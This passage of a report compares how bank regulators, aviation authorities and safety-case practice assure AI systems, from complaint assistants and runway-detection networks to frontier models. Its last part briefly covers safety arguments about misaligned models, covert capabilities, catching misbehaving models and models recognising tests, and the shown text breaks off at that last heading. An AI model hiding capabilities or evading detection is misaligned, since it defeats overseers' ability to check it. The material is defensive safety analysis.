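| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human review, performance monitoring, reporting |
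| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

It also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing a risk rating on the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets the system decide, and how closely people oversee it, more than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better way to separate uses of AI than the dividing line in SR 26-2, which would exclude both systems.

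Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the components. For the complaints assistant, the bank might write down what the assistant may and may not do, which accounts it can read, and when a person has to take over. A bank can have staff approve each reply before it goes out ("human-in-the-loop"), or have them watch the system with a real ability to stop it ("human-on-the-loop"). At 5,000 complaints a day and three minutes a reply, approving everything would take about 31 people working full time. The bank would probably reserve approval for refusals and large sums. (The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework itself, and then had a person review, edit and approve it.)

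The model risk management component comes closest to addressing validation. According to Morrison Foerster, some established principles "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt them to systems that change often or answer the same question differently each time. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. This is good advice because an average score would hide the ignored fraud reports. But the OCC doesn't require a particular number of tests or failure rate, so one bank could launch its assistant after 300 test conversations and another after 300,000.

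The framework creates no new expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. But a bank that knows which questions its examiner may ask will prepare answers to them, and Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. The OCC also insists that AI isn't a separate category of risk, so a bad reply about fraud goes to the people who already handle compliance failures, and the bank doesn't need a new AI department before anyone can act on it.

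### The UK and Singapore

CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. The UK's model risk principles, SS1/23, come from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. They took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. SS1/23's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical output, so a British bank would find it much harder to argue that a complaints assistant falls outside the definition because it writes sentences.

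Under SS1/23, banks should also make a senior manager responsible for model risk. But its approach to validation is close to the American one, with independent review, comparison with outcomes and regular monitoring. Including the assistant means someone has to validate it, but that person still has no right answer to compare its replies with.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore took a different approach by proposing guidelines on AI risk in general. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Controls on data, fairness, human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes would depend on the rating. The complaints assistant would be covered whether or not it counts as a model.

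| Document | Does it cover a generative assistant? | Effect on a bank that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011, now replaced) | Unclear | Examiners could criticise the bank |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | No | No criticism for that alone |
| State supervisors' framework (2026) | Yes | Depends on whether examiners use it |
| OCC framework (2026) | Yes | None directly, but examiners may ask about the same points |
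| SS1/23 (UK) | Probably, because output can be qualitative | Supervisors can press the bank to fix it |
| Singapore's proposal (2025) | Yes | Could affect the authority's view of the bank's risk |

### A gap or a choice

The American exclusion has two plausible explanations. One is that regulators realised their method didn't work for generative AI and had nothing to replace it with. The other is that they deliberately left these systems to the general duties that apply to everything a bank does.

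The agencies' statements support the first explanation. They said they excluded these models because the models were novel, and didn't claim that other rules were already sufficient. They also planned to ask the public for information, which regulators don't usually do when they think a problem is solved. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves, especially about agents. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is poor evidence of a gap in banking rules, since the count isn't limited to banks and there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021.

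The second explanation fits what regulators did next. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. The OCC then told its examiners to treat AI as part of existing risks, which is roughly what Harker had recommended. On this view, a bank should manage the assistant as it manages its human complaint handlers, with refund limits and spot checks instead of formal validation.

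The comparison with employees is useful but incomplete, because different employees make different mistakes. A handler who misunderstands overdraft fees might misinform their own customers for a week, while an assistant with the same misunderstanding would give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. But once the bank finds the assistant's error, it can correct every future reply at once and search the records for everyone affected. Whether the assistant is safer than the staff depends a lot on how fast the bank finds its errors, which is the weakest part of validation.

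General duties also work only if examiners enforce them, and in August two of the agencies narrowed what examiners look for. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that new standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. If the assistant wrongly refuses to refund 1,000 fees of $35, the bank keeps $35,000 that it owes customers. The loss is serious for many of them but far too small to threaten a bank with $30 billion in assets. Consumer-protection law still applies, but someone has to notice the pattern first. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed for growing risks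 from AI.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The regulators left a gap in method, because the general duties don't include a way to establish that free text is correct. They also chose to fill that gap with questions from examiners instead of rules. This choice is defensible while the methods are immature, and the OCC's framework is a better guide to the complaints assistant than SR 11-7 was. But under this approach, what evidence a bank must produce is left almost entirely to the bank and its examiner.

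To test whether this is enough, an outside panel could review a few thousand real replies from assistants at several banks, without seeing the results of the banks' own monitoring. If the banks had already caught most of the serious errors, general duties would be working even without a formal method of validation. If the panel kept finding ignored fraud reports in complaints that the banks had closed as resolved, the exclusion would look much more like a gap. The panel should also review replies from human staff, because an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is hard to judge without knowing whether people make half as many serious mistakes or ten times as many.

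If examiners use their powers over unsafe practices to make a bank fix or withdraw an assistant before many customers complain, then leaving generative AI out of the model guidance has done little harm. Comparing countries could also help show whether the omission matters, because banks that operate in New York, London and Singapore often use the same assistant in all three. If staff in London and Singapore test it more thoroughly and find errors that staff in New York miss, the difference in guidance would be the first explanation to investigate.

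## Aviation: can safety be shown before approval?

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its design, including the software, is safe before the aircraft carries passengers, whereas a bank can launch a model and then count and correct its mistakes. The aviation regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA in the EU.

Engineers first list what could go wrong with each system and how bad the result could be. The worst result determines the software's assurance level, which sets how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. The table shows the failure rates that regulators use for large airliners. The last column applies the zero-failure bound from the example of the bank's complaints assistant to flight hours.

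| Worst result of a failure | Software level | Tolerated about once in | Failure-free hours that would show this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 10 million | 30 million |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | C | 100,000 | 300,000 |
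| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse than that, so they allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the allowance.

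### Tracing code to requirements

Nobody can run a three-billion-hour test. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years. If engineers found and fixed a bug during the test, they would have to start it again.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and explained why backups don't solve it. Two hydraulic pumps that wear out independently will rarely fail in the same hour, so engineers can multiply two modest failure rates to get a tiny one. But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Even programs written by separate teams may fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't would again take far too much testing.

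Regulators therefore examine how the manufacturer built the software instead of asking for a measured failure rate. They usually do this under DO-178C, an industry standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. At the standard's higher levels, every line of code must trace back to a written requirement, and every requirement must have tests.

Suppose the software is required to sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the height with 500 and the line that checks the gear. At Level A, the tests also have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here: gear up at 499 feet (warning), gear down at 499 feet (silence) and gear up at 501 feet (silence).

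Tracing code back to requirements is just as useful. If a line of code serves no requirement, either someone forgot to write the requirement or the line shouldn't be there.

Even for ordinary software, this method can show that code meets its requirements but not that the requirements are right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software broadly did what its designers had specified, which included pushing the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. No one has confirmed by measurement that software developed to Level A fails only once in a billion hours. Regulators trust it because of careful engineering judgement and a very good safety record, so it would be unfair to demand from AI a statistical proof that conventional software has never provided.

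### What a trained network breaks

Suppose the manufacturer instead trains a neural network on 50,000 recorded approaches to give the same gear warning. The network may behave almost identically, but the 500-foot figure appears nowhere in it. Engineers cannot identify the weights that implement the requirement or show that a given weight serves no purpose.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by aerospace industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that a standard measure of test quality also stops working for neural networks. In ordinary software, testers check how much of the code their tests have run to find branches that no test has tried. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

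The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE had already compared machine learning with existing aviation standards and published the result as AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) also outlines what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the gap analysis found that the existing standards weren't designed for specifications that exist only as data. Missing training data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary tests may not find. Designers and users may also struggle to interpret what the network does, and its statistical error rates are hard to reconcile with conventional systems that require definite answers. The analysis concluded that traditional methods weren't sufficient on their own.

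Once its weights are fixed, a neural network responds consistently to similar inputs. The difficulty is that its developers chose the training examples and method but did not write the rules it follows.

### Learning assurance and the runway

EASA's main answer is "learning assurance", systematic work to find and correct errors in how a network learns and to show that the network meets its requirements on new inputs. Developers still write requirements and test against them, but much of the evidence now concerns the data.

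A camera system that finds the runway shows how this works. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) includes one from the Swiss firm Daedalean among its examples. Suppose a system of this kind is meant for hard runways in daylight and only gives the pilot guidance, which puts it at Level 1 on EASA's scale for AI. (These AI levels are separate from the software levels A to D. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 works with little or no human involvement.)

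The first task is to state the conditions in which the system has to work. "Hard runways in daylight" describes them for the whole system, but the network needs its own operational design domain, defined in terms that apply to images, such as the runway's size in the frame, the angle of the sun and the amount of haze.

The domain then determines which data the developers need. If they divide distance, sun angle, haze, runway width and camera angle into four ranges each, they get 1,024 combinations. A low sun with thick haze may be rare in the flight records, but the developers can't leave it out, because that's when the runway's edges are hardest to see. They also have to check the labels, because a network trained on misplaced runway corners will reproduce the mistake.

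The test images have to be independent of the training images. Two minutes of video at 30 frames a second provide 3,600 pictures, but all show one runway on one afternoon. If the developers put half in the training set and half in the test set, the test will make the network look much better than it is. EASA also wants developers to put numerical limits on how much worse the network might perform on new images, and to check that small disturbances, such as a smear on the lens, don't ruin the result.

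The developers train the network on the ground, freeze it so it can't learn in flight, and then move it to the aircraft's computer. The move can change the network's behaviour, for example if they store the weights less precisely to save memory. Running the same test images through the installed version shows whether its estimates of the runway corners' positions have changed.

Finally, the aircraft needs a way to detect errors and a safe fallback. A separate program could compare the network's position estimate with satellite navigation and hide the guidance if the two disagree. The pilot would then land by sight. If the network misplaced the runway on 1 approach in 10,000 and the monitor missed 1 in 1,000 of those errors, bad guidance would reach the pilot about once in 10 million approaches. That calculation only works if the two fail independently. If the monitor used the same camera,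 a low sun could cause both to fail, which is the problem Butler and Finelli found with backup software.

These steps could make a good case for an aid that a pilot can ignore in clear daylight, but they don't yet support automatic landing in fog. EASA will initially accept machine learning only below software Levels A and B, and it won't lower the required level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

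The FAA has worked with Collins Aerospace on a real example, a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a Level D function. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the network could meet existing airworthiness requirements, using evidence about its design domain, training data and test results. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so testers should be able to calculate the right answer for any flight. This is good evidence that the framework can handle a narrow model whose mistakes are mild, but we can infer little from it about a model whose correct answers nobody can calculate.

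### The same questions for a language model

At EASA's AI conference in September 2026, developers demonstrated software that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

Suppose an airline gives its crews a language model for the same job. A crew has a hydraulic fault, storms at its destination and 70 minutes of fuel. The model suggests an airport 25 minutes away with a long runway, but doesn't account for a notice that half the runway is closed for repairs.

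| Question | Runway network | Language model advising the crew |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could an error be? | Misplaced guidance that the pilot can see is wrong | Anything from a clumsy summary to a landing on a runway that is too short |
| Where does it have to work? | In conditions that instruments can measure | On known aircraft and routes, but with problems and wordings that nobody can list |
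| Is the training data suitable? | The developers can count and inspect the images | The airline usually can't see the data |
| Is the installed version the tested one? | Engineers can compare outputs on the same images | Engineers can do much the same if the supplier allows the airline to keep one version with fixed settings |
| What would catch an error? | A second source of position | Software can check runway lengths and fuel, but may not notice what the answer left out |
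| What is the fallback? | The view from the window | Manuals and a call to the airline, if the crew has time and realises that something is wrong |

Freezing the model is the easy part of showing safety before approval. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A language model can be either.

The design domain is a much bigger problem. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's personal essay on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace a network's output to a rule, but they can show that the output arose under conditions for which they tested the network. Khlaaf's argument about missing design domains is therefore stronger in aviation than elsewhere, because a model whose domain can't be described has neither traceability nor the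 substitute for it.

The FAA's approach leads to the same difficulty. It calls for evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. An airline could measure a language model's expected error by sampling questions, and its sensitivity by rewording them. But the airline can't show that its data cover every valid question about a flight in trouble.

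Having a person in the cockpit doesn't remove the problem. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Following bad advice about cruising altitude wastes some fuel, but a pilot with a hydraulic fault and little time may have no good way to check advice about where to land.

Controllers could use AI for the much narrower job of catching readback errors. When a controller tells a crew to descend to 12,000 feet, the crew repeats the instruction, and a mismatch can be dangerous. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, describes a demonstration of speech recognition that detects these mismatches. Speech varies a lot, but testers can play thousands of recorded exchanges to the system and count how many mismatches it misses.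 Even if a general-purpose model did the transcription, the system would still only check whether the readback matched the instruction. An assistant that answered "Which of these six aircraft should land first?" would be much harder to test, because two good controllers might disagree.

### What the new documents cover

Neither regulator has finished general rules for certifying machine learning. The main documents are at different stages, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the industry standard as a draft.

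| Document | Scope | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, with a first edition for Levels C and D only | Draft, with publication now planned for 31 December |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September |
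| EASA's second proposal | Applying the general framework to particular parts of aviation | Planned for 2026, but still to come in September |
| Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper | Adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Not binding; comments closed on 12 August |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for AI safety, without detailed certification rules | First version published in 2024, with later revisions intended |

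Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for the industry standard, so the committee missed it by at least five months. The delay matters because EASA wants the standard to support its own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that the standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product.

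That disagreement could matter a lot for general-purpose models. A manufacturer that buys a language model can rarely document how the supplier collected the training data, but it can test the version it installs. The FAA's emphasis on the finished product might therefore give the manufacturer an easier route to approval. But the billion-hour problem is worst for finished-product tests, so this route is much more plausible at Level D than at Level A.

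Europe's proposed aviation rules mostly leave generative AI for later. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend the framework in NPA 2025-07 to generative AI, reinforcement learning and other methods. Language models can fall outside the first proposal for two reasons: they are generative, and developers often use reinforcement learning to train them. EUROCAE doesn't expect its analysis of reinforcement learning until mid-2027.

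EASA's latest concept paper goes further, and EASA (2026) describes it as completing the technical scope of its AI roadmap. According to mefby, the paper covers large language models but treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what regulators can currently certify. It would also allow off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on how serious their failures could be. The distinction between language models and general intelligence is sensible if it depends on the model's task and the controls around the model. It would be hard to apply to the model alone, since the same language model can check readbacks or give open-ended advice.

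The American position also remains unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US government's transport research repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. But its research ended in September 2024, so it's a weak guide to the latest methods.

### Strict rules on board, looser ones elsewhere

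There is a good case that this caution shows the framework is working. Regulators found that their method didn't fit trained networks, so they restricted approvals and began with functions whose failures do little harm. The FAA prefers to introduce new methods only where existing ones are clearly inadequate, so most of the existing methods still apply to the rest of the aircraft. US bank regulators also recognised that their model guidance didn't suit generative AI, but banks could keep using the technology, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't install a system without the required evidence.

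The counterargument is that a lot of safety work happens outside the certified aircraft. Mechanics look up repair instructions, dispatchers plan fuel and routes, and instructors decide when a pilot is ready. A language model could give a mechanic the wrong torque for a wheel bolt without any certified software failing.

EASA has a reasonable test for such tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on that output in safety-related work. A mechanic who uses a language model to find the right page of the manual, and then reads the value there, is checking the output, so the model may not need qualification. But after 200 correct answers, the mechanic may stop opening the manual. The tool will then need qualification even though neither it nor its official purpose has changed, and the regulator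 is unlikely to know.

Training raises a similar problem. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes how machine learning could use data on each pilot to adapt their lessons. If the software moves a student on from engine-failure training too early, the harm may appear years later in another company's aircraft. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its new rules, lists regulations the agency intends to amend on maintenance, flight operations, crew licensing, air traffic services and ground handling. The gap is therefore partly a matter of timing, but airlines can adopt office software much faster than EASA can amend regulations.

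The FAA's own traffic-planning system, SMART, shows how different the process can be outside the aircraft. It combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend schedules. In September, the US transportation secretary said that AI would enter the airspace gradually and under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Five days later, the FAA introduced SMART around Washington, D.C., and seven weeks later, on 10 November, it expanded the system nationwide.

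Two weeks after that, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no substantive information "proving the system was properly validated" (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). Such evidence may exist without the lawmakers having seen it. The FAA says SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system and played no part in a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November. SMART also isn't known to be a general-purpose model. Still, an aircraft manufacturer would have to show the regulator its validation before putting a new system into service.

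Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA is also exploring the use of AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft. If an engineer asks a language model whether 4,000 test results satisfy 900 requirements and doesn't check the answer, an error could make the approval less reliable, even for an aircraft that contains no AI.

### What a first generative approval would have to show

The best candidate is probably a modest Level D tool, such as an assistant that finds the passage in the aircraft's manual that answers a crew's question. The crew would see the original passage, so the main risk, as with the herb-and-drug app, is that the model picks the wrong one.

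The manufacturer would first have to define a domain of permitted questions, such that the system can check whether each question falls within it while running. The system could accept questions about one aircraft type, one version of the manual and certain phases of flight, and refuse everything else. Testers would need to try questions near these limits, including ones from tired crews with noisy microphones. As with the insulin assistant, refusing a reasonable question, such as one about smoke in the cabin, would count as a failure.

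Testing to the failure rates in the table is less daunting than it first appears. The manufacturer would need 3,000 failure-free hours to support a rate of one minor failure in 1,000 hours, and 300,000 hours for a major failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect the 300,000 hours in a year with the assistant's answers hidden from the crew. Because crews would consult the tool only twice a flight, regulators should probably also require testing on a set number of realistic questions. The assistant's failures must also be no worse than major for this much testing to be enough, which is why showing the original passage matters so much.

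Testing with hidden answers can't show how crews respond to mistakes, so the manufacturer could put crews in a simulator and plant errors, such as the correct procedure for the wrong hydraulic pump. Suppose 40 crews each face five planted errors and follow 60 of the 200. The manufacturer couldn't then claim that the pilot is a reliable check, however accurate the assistant normally is. It would have to redesign the display, add an automatic check or restrict the tool to use before departure.

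After approval, the airline would have to keep the questions and answers to investigate incidents and notice when crews started asking about things outside the tested domain. According to mefby, EASA's concept paper also proposes lowering the required assurance level by one for a proven improvement in safety, except for the most catastrophic failures. If the assistant helped crews find the right procedure 30 seconds sooner in a real emergency, this could be a strong reason to approve it, but the manufacturer would need to compare crews using the assistant with crews using the existing manual and a good search function.

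## Safety cases for general-purpose models

The evidence for a cockpit manual assistant would include hidden trials on real flights and tests with crews in simulators. Someone then has to explain why this evidence shows the product is safe. In several industries, that explanation is a formal document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

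Britain developed safety cases after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025). The nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and defence, rail and offshore oil followed. Under older rules, a regulator might specify how thick a pipe had to be, and the operator showed that its pipe complied. With a safety case, the operator has to work out what could go wrong and convince others that it has dealt with those risks.

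The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a safety case for clinical software. Under its DCB0129 standard, manufacturers of health IT must appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case report. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* says the manufacturer must share this report with any hospital or clinic that deploys the software. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, lets a manufacturer keep its files private and disclose only the risks that remain. NHS England's *DCB0129* announces a review of the standard and its companion for organisations that use the software, to keep both in line with new technology.

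### A note-taking tool in a clinic

Suppose a company sells a tool that listens to appointments and uses a language model to draft the doctor's notes. Hawkins shows how to start with the example of an insulin pump. The claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" means little until the manufacturer states which pump it means, what counts as routine, and how safe is adequate. The note-taking company's case might look like this:

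- Main claim: the tool is adequately safe for routine appointments at this clinic.
  - Context: this covers version 3.2, adult patients who speak English, and doctors who read and sign every note. "Adequately safe" means that the company has reduced each risk as low as reasonably practicable.
  - Argument: the tool is adequately safe if the company has controlled every serious hazard.
    - Claim 1: the tool rarely records a wrong drug or dose. Evidence: two clinicians marked the notes from 2,000 recorded appointments.
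    - Claim 2: the tool rarely leaves out an allergy or a warning sign. Evidence: actors mentioned 500 of these in passing, and testers counted how many reached the notes.
    - Claim 3: doctors catch most of the remaining errors. Evidence: the company planted 200 errors in draft notes, and doctors corrected 150.
    - Claim 4: the company has found every serious hazard. Evidence: workshops with doctors, and incident reports from clinics that use similar tools.

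Laying out the argument like this makes its weak points easier to find. If the tool makes a serious error in 1 note in 200 and doctors miss a quarter of these, 1 signed note in 800 contains a serious error. A clinic with 400 appointments a day would file one such note every two days, and somebody has to decide whether that's acceptable. The calculation assumes that busy doctors read as carefully as the ones in the experiment. They may not, and safety engineers call a reason like this to doubt a claim a "defeater".

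Hawkins also wants engineers to separate evidence about a hazard from evidence about how far to trust that evidence. The clinic can cite its doctors' correction of 150 planted errors as evidence about the hazard, but how much weight that result deserves depends on how closely the planted errors resembled real ones. Safety cases that mix the two kinds of evidence tend to become long and rambling, and readers lose track of the main argument.

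Safety cases look well suited to AI because the regulator sets a goal and lets the firm choose how to show that it has met the goal. The firm doesn't have to trace each line of code to a requirement, which it couldn't do for a neural network, or wait for a loan to default to find out whether an output was right. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this flexibility will keep the method useful even if AI develops rapidly. The drawback is that the firm that wants to sell the product also picks the evidence and writes the argument.

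The method works reasonably well for the clinic's tool, because the tool has one task and clinicians can check its notes against recordings. Claim 4 is the hardest to support, as it would be for most complex products.

### Safety cases for whole models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) rather than for the products that use them. The UK AI Security Institute made this a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with researchers at the institute, gives a detailed template for the risk of cyberattacks. It distinguishes three arguments a developer could make, which are that the model is unable to do the harm even without safeguards, that the safeguards prevent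 it, or that the model is able to do it but reliably behaves well. The template uses the inability argument because it was the simplest and the one developers mostly relied on at the time.

Newer work relies less on inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case for a company called RobotCorp that builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind. It lists the case's known defeaters and notes that many would defeat an argument from inability alone. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue about the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later ones concern how likely Anthropic is to catch a misbehaving model.

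### An inability argument, step by step

The template by Goemans and colleagues starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into narrower claims that tests can support.

| Step | What the developer argues | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The easiest harmful use is helping a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model can't do this, it can't help with harder attacks. | An easier route to harm exists that nobody listed |
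| Proxy tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws in practice systems requires the same skills as a real attack. | The exercises leave out a skill at which the model is good |
| Evaluation | Non-experts with the model do worse on these tasks than apprentices do. | The testers didn't get the best out of the model |

Suppose non-experts solve 2 of 20 tasks alone and 3 with a model's help, while apprentices solve 9. The developer has decent evidence that the model doesn't raise non-experts to apprentice level. A year later, non-experts using the developer's next model solve 11. The old argument may have been sound, but it doesn't apply to the new model, so the developer now has to argue that its safeguards work.

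Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* assessed Claude Opus 4. Anthropic found that the analysis also covered Opus 4.1, but not the later Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

An inability argument can also lapse because the tests become too easy. If a model solves all 20 tasks, the developer can't tell whether it is slightly better than an apprentice or far better. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had hit their ceiling, so the company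 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "below 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 40% chance.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research, not on the survey. Axios reports that by August Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability. Inability arguments are therefore weaker for more capable models, where they are needed more.

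### Missing hazards and missing thresholds

Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list new kinds of cyberattack in advance. Under their template, the developer monitors how people use the model after release and updates the safety case if a new risk appears. This helps the developer respond to a novel attack, but it doesn't show that none will occur, and the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

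Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this step from a safety engineering perspective. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. They also ask who decides what counts as a hazard. One influential framework for frontier safety cases covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A chatbot that flatters users and worsens their mental health could fall outside this definition.

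A safety case limited to catastrophes can supplement a hospital's or bank's own checks on a product, but it can't replace them.

Developers also have no agreed threshold for "safe enough". Aviation regulators use one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. The RobotCorp case sets a numerical target of 1 in 10,000, but its table of defeaters lists the lack of a derivation for that number as unresolved. A model could also pass separate thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control while its total risk is too high.

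British regulators often ask firms to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this could help with frontier models. It probably could for ordinary harms, but they point out that if a model had any chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. No precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer couldn't use the rule to decide when it had done enough.

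### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have prevented the loss. The people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) later described a culture of "paper safety", in which outside contractors produced long documents that missed obvious risks.

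Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies partly in the method. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and will probably find some. Hawkins accepts that this happens in current practice. He also accepts her complaints that firms write safety cases after finishing the design and treat them as a form to fill in.

It's hard to say how well safety cases work overall. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, writes that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so the comparison can't show that safety cases made it worse. But Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack of evidence that safety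 cases work as a regulatory tool.

Anthropic's staff survey shows how the same bias can enter a frontier safety argument without anyone acting in bad faith. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs on "ruling out" a higher risk level. Anthropic asked five people whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify them, and METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard. But Anthropic followed up only on worrying answers, so anyone who had misread the question in the reassuring direction had no similar chance to correct their answer.

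The months of public use that METR itself cites are better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, though the two arguments may sound similar. A model that was automating a field of science would be hard to miss, while a fire hazard can go unnoticed until it causes a fire.

### When a model recognises the test

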